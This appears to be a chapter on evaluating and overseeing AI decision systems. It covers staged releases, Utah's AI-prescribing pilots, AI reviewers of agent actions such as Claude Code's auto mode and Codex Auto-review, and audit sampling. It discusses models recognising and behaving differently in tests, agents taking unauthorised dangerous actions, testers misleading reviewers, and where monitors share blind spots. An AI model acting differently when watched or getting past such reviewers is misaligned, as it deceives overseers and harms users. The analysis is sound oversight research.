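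The system's surroundings can differ between testing and live use even when its inputs look the same. The database of past logins always responds in a test, but in live use it sometimes times out and returns an empty record, which looks just like the record of a customer who has never logged in before. People also react to a live system. A customer locked out by mistake tries again several times, and the system may classify the repeated attempts as an attack.

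Some AI models can also recognise a test. This can badly mislead regulators, as it did when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have improved a great deal since, and there is little reason to think they have become worse at this.

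A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if it does behave differently, extra test cases don't help. Even after three million clean decisions in a recognisable test, the rule of three can't be used to estimate how often the system fails when it sees no sign of a test. A crude version of this problem could easily arise at the invented company. If engineers create all the test accounts the day before a test, none will have any history, and a system that has learned to treat empty accounts leniently will lock out very few of them.

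The best protection against a system behaving differently in tests is to test it on real records, with nothing added that marks them as a test. The company can also compare how often the system locks similar customers' accounts in the test and in live use. If it locks 8 in 1,000 in the test and 12 in 1,000 in live use, something differs, even if nobody knows yet which locks are wrong. Matching rates are weaker evidence that the system behaves the same way, because it could lock the same share of accounts but choose them less well.

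### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes the system to real conditions while limiting the harm it can do. It often begins with a silent run, also called shadow mode, in which the new system receives real requests and records what it would have decided, while the old process makes the decisions that take effect.

Suppose clerks still handle 200,000 actions a day, as in the earlier comparison, and the system disagrees with them on 0.5%. Then 21 people could review all 1,000 daily disagreements, spending ten minutes on each. This is more efficient than checking cases at random because errors by either side are concentrated in the disagreements. According to the National Academies, makers of self-driving cars similarly record data selectively when the AI and the driver disagree. The method cannot find errors that the system and the clerks both make.

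A silent run also gives the company information it can't get once the system is live. When the system would have locked an account and the clerk did not, the company can see what happened next. If the customer goes on buying groceries as usual, the lock would have been wrong. After the release, the lock would prevent those purchases. But a silent system doesn't affect customers or thieves, so the company learns nothing about how they will respond to it.

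Next, the new version takes over a small share of live work. If the invented company gives it 1% of customers, it will handle about 20,000 actions and wrongly lock out two people a day. A fault that affected one action in a hundred would lock out about 200 people a day at this stage, compared with 20,000 at full volume if nothing else stopped it. The company should choose the customers at random, since volunteers are likely to have newer phones and more patience than other customers.

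Small stages expose large faults but often miss small ones. Over a week at 1% of customers, the company expects 14 wrongful lockouts. If the new version were 50% worse, it would expect 21, but a version that was no worse would produce 21 or more about one week in twenty. At 10% of customers, the expected numbers are 140 and 210, and a version that was no worse would almost never produce 210 by chance. The 1% stage can therefore show that it is safe to go to 10%, but not that the new version meets its limit.

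Each stage must also last longer than the slowest feedback that matters. The company holds back goods for seven days after an address change, so a one-week stage would end before anyone could complain about a missing parcel. Thieves may take even longer to react. While the new version covers 1% of customers, a thief who attacks 100 accounts will meet it about once and has little chance to learn its weaknesses. Losses from theft might not rise until after full release, so the company should keep the old version ready until well after that.

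The company should set the conditions for moving to the next stage, or returning to the previous one, before the first stage begins. Bootstrapping gives a rough guide to how much to increase exposure at each stage. Going from 1% to 10% to 100% increases it tenfold each time. The bootstrapping calculation doesn't justify increases that large for an AI system without strong prior evidence, and smaller steps such as 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% would be more cautious.

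### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot in Utah applies staged release to medicine. The company Nolla Health offers an app that photographs an adult's face, asks about symptoms and prescribes treatment for mild or moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company described three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
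2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives much the same schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on the details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

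If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it is about 0.6%. (ABC News leaves unclear whether the 500 include the first 100. If they don't, the bound is 0.5%.) To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the pilot would need 30,000 patients without a serious error. The first two stages can therefore rule out a system that is often dangerous, but not one that seriously harms one patient in 500.

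To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Even if physicians disagree with only 5 prescriptions in 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements will be harmless, because two good dermatologists may choose different creams. Physicians may also agree too readily if they see the AI's recommendation first, as the randomised trial of data analysts suggests. The same caution applies to Nolla's claim, reported by ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

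According to the state's page, the system must also miss none of its "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a human, for example because the patient is pregnant or has severe acne. With 100 patients, hundreds of cases would mean several per patient, and those wouldn't be independent, because a system that overlooks a pregnancy once will probably overlook it again at the next refill.

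In Nolla's Utah pilot, patients' safety depends more on the limits placed on the AI than on what a few hundred cases can show. The AI can prescribe only certain low-risk creams and gels, and patients can reach a physician at any hour. Nolla must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, stop the AI from prescribing alone, and return to physician review of every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods in its approved proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. This should stop Nolla from switching to an untested procedure partway through, but whether it also prevents smaller updates to the model depends on how precisely the proposal describes the model.

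Another Utah pilot has a stricter requirement for a simpler task. Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs but can't start new ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to 99%. If no serious errors were found, those stages would give upper bounds of about 1.2% and 0.3% on the rate of serious errors.

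The state has already had to correct one such rule. A third company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for a wide range of drugs. Originally, the AI could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, even if most were for common blood-pressure tablets and only a few were for another group of drugs. It would then have begun renewing all of them without prior review. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group.

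## Using AI reviewers to check every decision

A version of the invented system that passes its tests and completes a staged release will still wrongly lock out about 200 customers a day. An AI reviewer can check all 2 million actions for these errors, cheaply and without fatigue. But because serious errors are rare, a reviewer that wrongly flags only a tiny share of good decisions can still raise far more false alarms than real ones.

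### From rules to people

Most designs filter decisions in steps, so that the expensive checks handle only a small share. Anthropic describes four steps in auto mode, the AI reviewer that has taken over most permission prompts in Claude Code:

1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through without review. They cover actions that change nothing, such as searching files, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
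2. A model makes a fast yes-or-no check of everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the fast check flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the model still objects, it blocks the action and the agent receives the reason, so that it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

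The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and the contents because outsiders may have written them. This means that if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

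### How well two reviewers performed

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic also tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of these, and adding the second look raised this to 17%.

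In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. If the true false-negative rate were 8%, the chance of nine or more misses would be about 2%. If it were 30%, the chance of nine or fewer would be about 3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. This rules out a reviewer that catches nearly everything and one that misses half, but the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12 to nearly 1 in 3.

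The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases. In the much larger experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the commands, but these were planted and clearly dangerous.

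Results can be far worse on other work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not, such as clean-up jobs that didn't specify what to remove. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the rules allow without review. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues say that these results reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. But an operator can't assume that a reviewer's error rates will carry over from one kind of work to another.

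OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate model decides whether the agent may do something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

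These counts measure how often the reviewer interrupts people, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the company measured misses on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached by, for example, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto mode caught 83%, but on a different set of real cases, so the two rates don't show that auto-review is better.

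Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic wrote in August that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this type of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and they report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer evaluates only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it doesn't check any harmful actions an agent can take inside it.

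### Why most flags are false

Anthropic's rates come from coding agents, so applying them to account security is only an illustration. Suppose the invented company's reviewer checks all 2 million daily actions, with a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It catches 166 of the 200 serious errors and misses 34. It also wrongly flags about 8,000 of the 1,999,800 good actions, so only 2% of its roughly 8,166 daily flags are for serious errors.

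This may be surprising for a reviewer that is right about 99.6% of good actions. But for every serious error there are about 10,000 good actions, and 0.4% of those is 40 false alarms. The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common errors are to begin with:

| Serious errors among the decisions checked | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
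| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

So as the company improves its system, its reviewer's flags become less likely to be right, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

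The number of blocked actions is also weak evidence that a reviewer is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

The company can make more of the reviewer's flags correct by using a simple rule to send it only locks, since no other decision can wrongly lock someone out. The company allows at most 10,000 locks a day, so errors would make up 2% of what the reviewer sees instead of 0.01%. At the same rates, the reviewer would still catch 166 errors but would wrongly flag only 39 of the 9,800 correct locks, so 81% of its flags would be real. In practice the share would be lower, because locks are harder to judge than password resets. If the reviewer wrongly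 flagged 5% of correct locks, a quarter of its flags would be real, which is still about twelve times the share when it checks every decision. The company would need separate checks for other harms, such as a change of address that sends a bank card to a thief.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

If the company doesn't narrow the check, it would need 170 people to read all 8,166 flags at ten minutes each. Each person would read 48 cases a shift and find about one real error. At the assumed salary of $30,000, finding one wrongful lockout would cost about $140, compared with about $1,200 for case-by-case approval even if people caught every one.

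The calculation assumes that readers recognise the real errors when they see them. People often miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched displays for a target. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. If the company's readers missed 30% of the 166 real errors, they would overlook 50. Together with the 34 that the AI reviewer missed, 84 of the 200 wrongful lockouts would then go uncorrected. (Studying a customer's case for ten minutes is a different task from scanning a display, so the true loss could be smaller.)

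Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people become readier to answer that nothing is there, although they don't get worse at telling targets from other things. Radiologists and airport screeners do this much as novices do. Telling people after each case whether they were right can strengthen the tendency, because they keep hearing that "nothing there" was the correct answer. But Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long stretches that followed. The company could therefore start each shift with a batch of known errors, with feedback, in addition to hiding a few among the day's cases.

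Doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Like the 93% approval rate in Claude Code, this rate doesn't prove carelessness, since such systems produce many clinically inappropriate warnings. But after correctly dismissing ten false warnings in a row, a doctor has little reason to read the next one closely.

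Sending people more flags could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who reviews 50 cases reliably and then becomes less reliable with each further case. When this reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 72% of actions. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that nobody has yet tested it on people, so the percentages can't guide staffing. An employer could look for the same pattern in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with a system less often as they tire.

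The best remedy may be to make false alarms so easy to resolve that nobody needs to read most of them. When the reviewer flags a lock, the company's system could ask the customer for a second proof of identity, which takes a genuine customer perhaps half a minute. Auto mode does something similar, since an agent that runs into a false alarm usually tries another way. The company's staff would then read only the cases that the identity check doesn't settle.

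### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

If the hypothetical system locks out screen-reader users because it mistakes them for attackers, a reviewer built on the same model will probably make the same mistake and approve the lockouts instead of flagging them to the company.

If the company measures the reviewer's false-negative rate on the system's real errors, the rate will include these shared mistakes, except any that people also missed. A rate measured on errors invented by testers may not include them, because those errors may be unlike the ones the system makes. This is a reason for caution about the 90.3% that Auto-review achieved on synthetic cases.

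Models can also be too lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. They rated work they had just produced more favourably in the same conversation than in a new one. In one setting, this made approval of an unsafe code change five times as likely. The bias was strongest for a model's own fresh output, so a test on fixed examples from other sources can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it will be in use. Starting a new conversation for the review is an easy fix, though it can't remove a blind spot that comes from training. Both auto mode and Auto-review keep the reviewer separate from the agent.

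An AI reviewer from another company may miss the same errors, because many models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

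Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine votes held about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of these mistakes may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

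Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers miss the same error. Let p₁ and p₂ be their false-negative rates, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The chance that both miss a given error is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the company uses two reviewers that each miss 17% of its 200 daily errors. About 6 errors a day would get past both if their misses were independent, and 34 would if they always missed the same ones. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found with one method for models of the same family, about 16 would get past both. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the company's shared misses to about 13. If the company instead kept the same family but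 found a second reviewer that missed only 8% of errors, the shared misses would fall to about 10.

In this example, a reviewer's accuracy matters more than how different it is, and the measurements are consistent with this. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share rose slightly.

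In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's ability than from its being a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

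*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that could rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems but not run them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that were correct rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three solutions and broke 13 that had been correct. A reviewer that can change decisions, rather than only block them, can therefore introduce new errors, especially when it is weaker than the system it reviews.

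On GitHub, most AI review is still done within one product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 249,000 AI-written pull requests that an AI had also reviewed. The same product had both written and reviewed 208,000 of them. (One product can run several models, so the reviewer wasn't always the same model as the writer.)

People can also miss what an AI reviewer misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% that auto mode stopped alone.

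Giving the reviewer different information may help more than changing the model. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by telling the reviewer more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but in a set that Apollo kept secret, auto mode also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Trębacz and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a code reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code.

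The invented company could give its reviewer facts that the lockout system doesn't use. For example, a customer may have called support that morning to ask how to set up a new phone. The reviewer might rate the login as suspicious as the system did, but the call would be a reason not to lock the customer out.

### Blocking beforehand or flagging afterwards

A reviewer can block a decision before it takes effect or flag it afterwards. If the invented company's reviewer blocks 166 wrongful locks, those customers never notice a problem. If it flags them instead and staff take two hours to respond, each customer loses access for that long. That is better than waiting for the customer to complain, but it may be too late for someone trying to pay for a train ticket. Once a bank card is in the post to a thief, a flag may do little more than help the company prepare for the next case.

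Blocking makes every decision wait for the reviewer, which is the main reason to run a fast check first. At auto mode's rates, the company's fast check would send about 170,000 good actions a day to the second look, instead of all 2 million. If the fast check took half a second and the second look five seconds, the average delay would be just under a second. Customers would hardly notice that delay when resetting a password, but a check on a card payment has to finish within milliseconds.

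Fully reviewing every piece of work takes more time and money. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude review GPT-5.5's work raised the average time per problem from 39 to 112 seconds and the cost from $0.19 to $0.44. The added time and cost are acceptable for code that nobody has released yet. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb report that the first AI review on GitHub typically arrives within about five minutes of the pull request.

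A false alarm also does more harm when the reviewer blocks actions, because it stops a good one. If the company blocked on the fast check alone, it would miss only 13 wrongful lockouts a day but stop 170,000 good actions. Adding the second look lets through 21 more wrongful lockouts a day and prevents 162,000 false alarms. Under the company's weights, 21 wrongful lockouts do as much harm as 1,050 unneeded messages. If a needless identity check is about as annoying as one such message, the second look is clearly worth having.

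When a reviewer flags decisions after they are made, a false alarm mostly wastes the reader's time. OpenAI's code reviewer works this way, leaving comments that a developer can ignore. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They consider a comment worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from its being wrong. Developers changed their code in response to 53% of the comments. A reviewer can reach such a rate more easily for code than for account lockouts because bugs are much more common than wrongful lockouts.

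A later check can also use evidence that didn't exist when the system acted. An hour after the system locks an account, the reviewer may have a record that the customer phoned to complain, or that someone tried the same stolen password on 40 other accounts. The check can take longer and use a more expensive model, because nobody is waiting for the result.

Operators can combine the two. OpenAI (2026) says that when it runs Codex internally, rules allow common harmless commands and Auto-review decides on requests to leave the sandbox. If security software later raises an alert about something Codex did, another AI agent reads the logs, including the user's original request and earlier approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. The team then judges whether the action was expected, an honest mistake or a real threat.

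The invented company could use its earlier sorting of actions to choose how to check each one. Password-reset links can go out under a simple rule. The reviewer should check an account lock before it takes effect, because the customer may need the account immediately. If the reviewer breaks down, the system should ask for a second proof of identity instead of locking accounts unchecked. A change of address can take effect at once and get a slower, more careful check afterwards. Nothing ships to the new address for seven days, so a flag within that week prevents theft as effectively as a block.

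## Estimating the true error rate from human-checked samples

The invented company's AI reviewer catches 166 of the day's 200 wrongful lockouts and misses 34, but the company knows none of these numbers. The company sees only about 8,166 flags, most of them false, and nearly 2 million unflagged actions. To estimate the number of errors, it needs people to check an audit sample, drawn so that the results can be generalized to the actions they don't check.

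### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every action is equally likely to be selected. If the company checks 1,000 actions a day, it will find a serious error about once every ten days.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many errors the checkers find. When errors are rare and independent, a count that averages k typically varies by about √k, so the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is 1/√k of the estimate. To get this down to 20%, the company needs to find 25 errors, which takes about 250,000 checks, or some 2,100 hours of work. At 1,000 checks a day, that would take 250 days. Getting it down to 10% would take a million checks.

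*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that, for a given relative precision, the number of cases to label is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If the company halves its error rate, it must label twice as many cases to measure the new rate with the same relative precision.

Small samples are also slow to reveal a change in the error rate. At 1,000 checks a day, a month's sample contains three serious errors on average. If the error rate doubled, the average would rise to six, but about one month in twelve would contain six or more even at the original rate.

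The same sample works much better for common errors. The system sends about 6,000 unneeded password-reset messages a day, so the checkers would find about 90 in a month and could estimate the rate to within about 11%. A random sample can also reveal unexpected kinds of error, because its selection doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong.

To find wrongful lockouts, people could check only the locks, of which the system makes at most 10,000 a day. Many other errors aren't confined to one type of action. A thief may get into an account through a password reset, a change of address or a login that the system should have stopped. This section therefore starts with the harder case, in which the 200 errors could be anywhere among the 2 million actions.

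### Checking more where the risk looks high

The company can check risky actions more often than others, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. The usual correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952. Let πᵢ be the chance that action i enters the sample, and let yᵢ be 1 if the action is a serious error and 0 if it isn't. The estimated number of errors is the sum, over all the actions in the sample, of

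yᵢ / πᵢ

An error that had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected counts as ten errors. The estimated total is right on average, because an error with probability πᵢ of being selected adds 1/πᵢ to the total if it is selected and 0 if it isn't, which averages to 1.

Suppose the company checks 500 of the 8,166 flagged actions and 500 of the 1,991,834 unflagged ones. Each flagged action has about a 1 in 16.3 chance of selection, so if the checkers find ten errors among them, those count as 163. Each unflagged action has a 1 in 3,984 chance. On 116 days out of 117, the checkers find no errors among the unflagged actions, and the company's estimate is about 166. On the remaining day they find one, and the estimate jumps to more than 4,000. The long-run average is correct, at 200, but a single day's estimate is not very useful.

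The company can reduce these swings by dividing the checks better. Neyman allocation makes the number of checks in each group proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is its error rate. Here it assigns 123 checks to flagged actions and 877 to unflagged ones. Although flagged actions are over a thousand times more likely to be errors, most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group because it is so large.

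| Division of 1,000 daily checks | Standard error after one day | Standard error after 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Random among all actions | 632 errors | 40 errors |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 371 errors | 23 errors |
| 123 flagged, 877 unflagged | 296 errors | 19 errors |

The best way to divide checks among groups is sometimes close to what a random sample would give. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of a language model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when checks were proportional to group size, and 2.41 under Neyman's rule. Most answers fell into one or two groups, so equal shares wasted checks on the small ones. The model's stated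 confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, but this didn't bias the results, because confidence only determined the groups, and the answers to check were chosen at random within each.

The weights are right only if the company knows each action's real chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. At Pinterest, a post's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even a post that looks perfectly safe can enter the sample. By contrast, Meta says its prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, so weighting cannot correct for violations in the rest.

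A case's actual chance of being checked can also differ from the planned one. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes this happening when reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos, to remove bad content quickly, and don't get to all the others. If the invented company planned 500 checks of unflagged actions but staff completed only 300, the planned weights would understate the errors in that group by 40%. The post recommends post-stratification, which means grouping the completed checks by score and weighting each group by its true share of all cases. This removes the bias if the cases staff skipped in each group are like the ones they checked.

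### Errors that the reviewer did not flag

Errors that the AI reviewer misses take effect unnoticed and are the hardest to count. Suppose people spend 250 hours checking 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and find no serious error, which has about a 60% chance of happening. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed errors is 1 in 10,000, or about 200 a day, while the true number is 34. The company can't rule out that its reviewer misses more than half of all errors, although it actually misses 17%. Measuring the 34 to within 20% would take almost 1.5 million checks, or about 12,200 hours.

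The company could instead plant test cases. It copies real actions, alters them so that locking the account would be wrong, and passes them to the reviewer without affecting any customer. With 400 planted cases, it can measure the reviewer's catch rate to within about two percentage points. If the rate is 83%, the 166 real errors the reviewer caught imply a total of 200.

But if planted errors are easier to recognise than real ones, the reviewer might catch 90% of them. The company would then estimate 184 errors in total and 18 missed ones, about half the true number. Planting more cases would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Pinterest similarly has to keep its set of trusted examples broad enough to check the people and models that label its content. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes an automated way to choose new examples that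 widen the set's coverage. The invented company could base planted cases on lockouts that the reviewer passed but customers successfully appealed, though these leave out errors that nobody appeals.

Capture-recapture needs no artificial cases. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For the company, the two catches are the real errors found by two AI reviewers, after people have confirmed the flags. Say the second reviewer catches 150 errors, of which 140 are among the 166 that the first one caught. The second reviewer found 84% of the first one's errors. If the two work independently, it should have found 84% of all errors too, so the total is

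166 × 150 / 140 = 178

The true total is 200. Together the reviewers found 176 errors, so the estimate leaves only two that both missed, when there are really 24. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 125 catches in common instead of 140. Reviewers with shared blind spots agree too often, and the method interprets their agreement as a sign that few errors remain. The company can usually treat the result as a minimum. (Reviewers with complementary strengths would have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high.)

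Adding a third reviewer doesn't help if all three lack the same information. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models sorted 150 failed agent runs into seven failure types. At least two models agreed on 88% of the runs. But under the researchers' rules, 45 of the runs belonged to two types that no model ever chose, because the records the models saw left out the data that defined those types.

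Customers' complaints would be a better second source of detected errors than another model, since customers know things the reviewers don't. But complaints may not be independent of the reviewers' findings either. For example, cases involving customers who use screen readers may be harder for reviewers to judge, and those customers may also be less able to use the appeal form.

### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

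A third approach is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). A model labels every case, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model is on average. The estimate is

(average machine label over all actions) + (average of human label minus machine label in the sample)

The reviewer model flags 0.4083% of all actions. In a large enough sample, the human labels would average 0.3983 percentage points less than the machine labels. Subtracting this difference gives an estimated error rate of 0.01% and removes the model's bias, however bad the model is. In each of the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, using machine labels without this correction gave a range that missed the true value.

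Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used the formula behind prediction-powered inference (PPI) since the 1970s. When the number of machine labels is very large, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the difference between human and machine labels, divided by the number of human labels. PPI therefore improves on using the human labels alone only when that difference varies less than the human labels do.

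The invented company is far from meeting this condition. Its reviewer is wrong on 8,034 actions a day, counting both false alarms and misses, while only 200 actions are serious errors. The basic method would need about 40 times as many human checks as counting the errors in a random sample.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a factor that is close to 1 if they are good and close to 0 if they are poor. Here the best factor is about 0.02, so the reviewer's labels barely affect the estimate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that no unbiased method using random samples can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. For the reviewer's flags, ρ is about 0.13, so the company would need 246,000 checks instead of 250,000.

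Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed two when the judging model is no more accurate than the model it judges. In their experiments, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof applies to new ones too. The limit also applies to the company's system, because the reviewer is wrong about 0.4% of actions, while the system it checks makes serious errors in only 0.01%.

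The reviewer is far more useful if the company considers only locks. With the same error rates, it would misjudge 73 locks in 10,000, while the system is wrong on about 200. The correlation rises to 0.82, and each human check is worth three made without the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of correct locks, which may be more realistic, each check would be worth only about 1.2.

The tuned version can give a worse estimate than human labels alone, because the company must estimate the best factor from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate when this happens in *No Free Lunch*. For data that follow a bell curve, the tuned version helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 labels. When serious errors are rare, most samples of a few hundred actions would contain none, so the company could not estimate the correlation.

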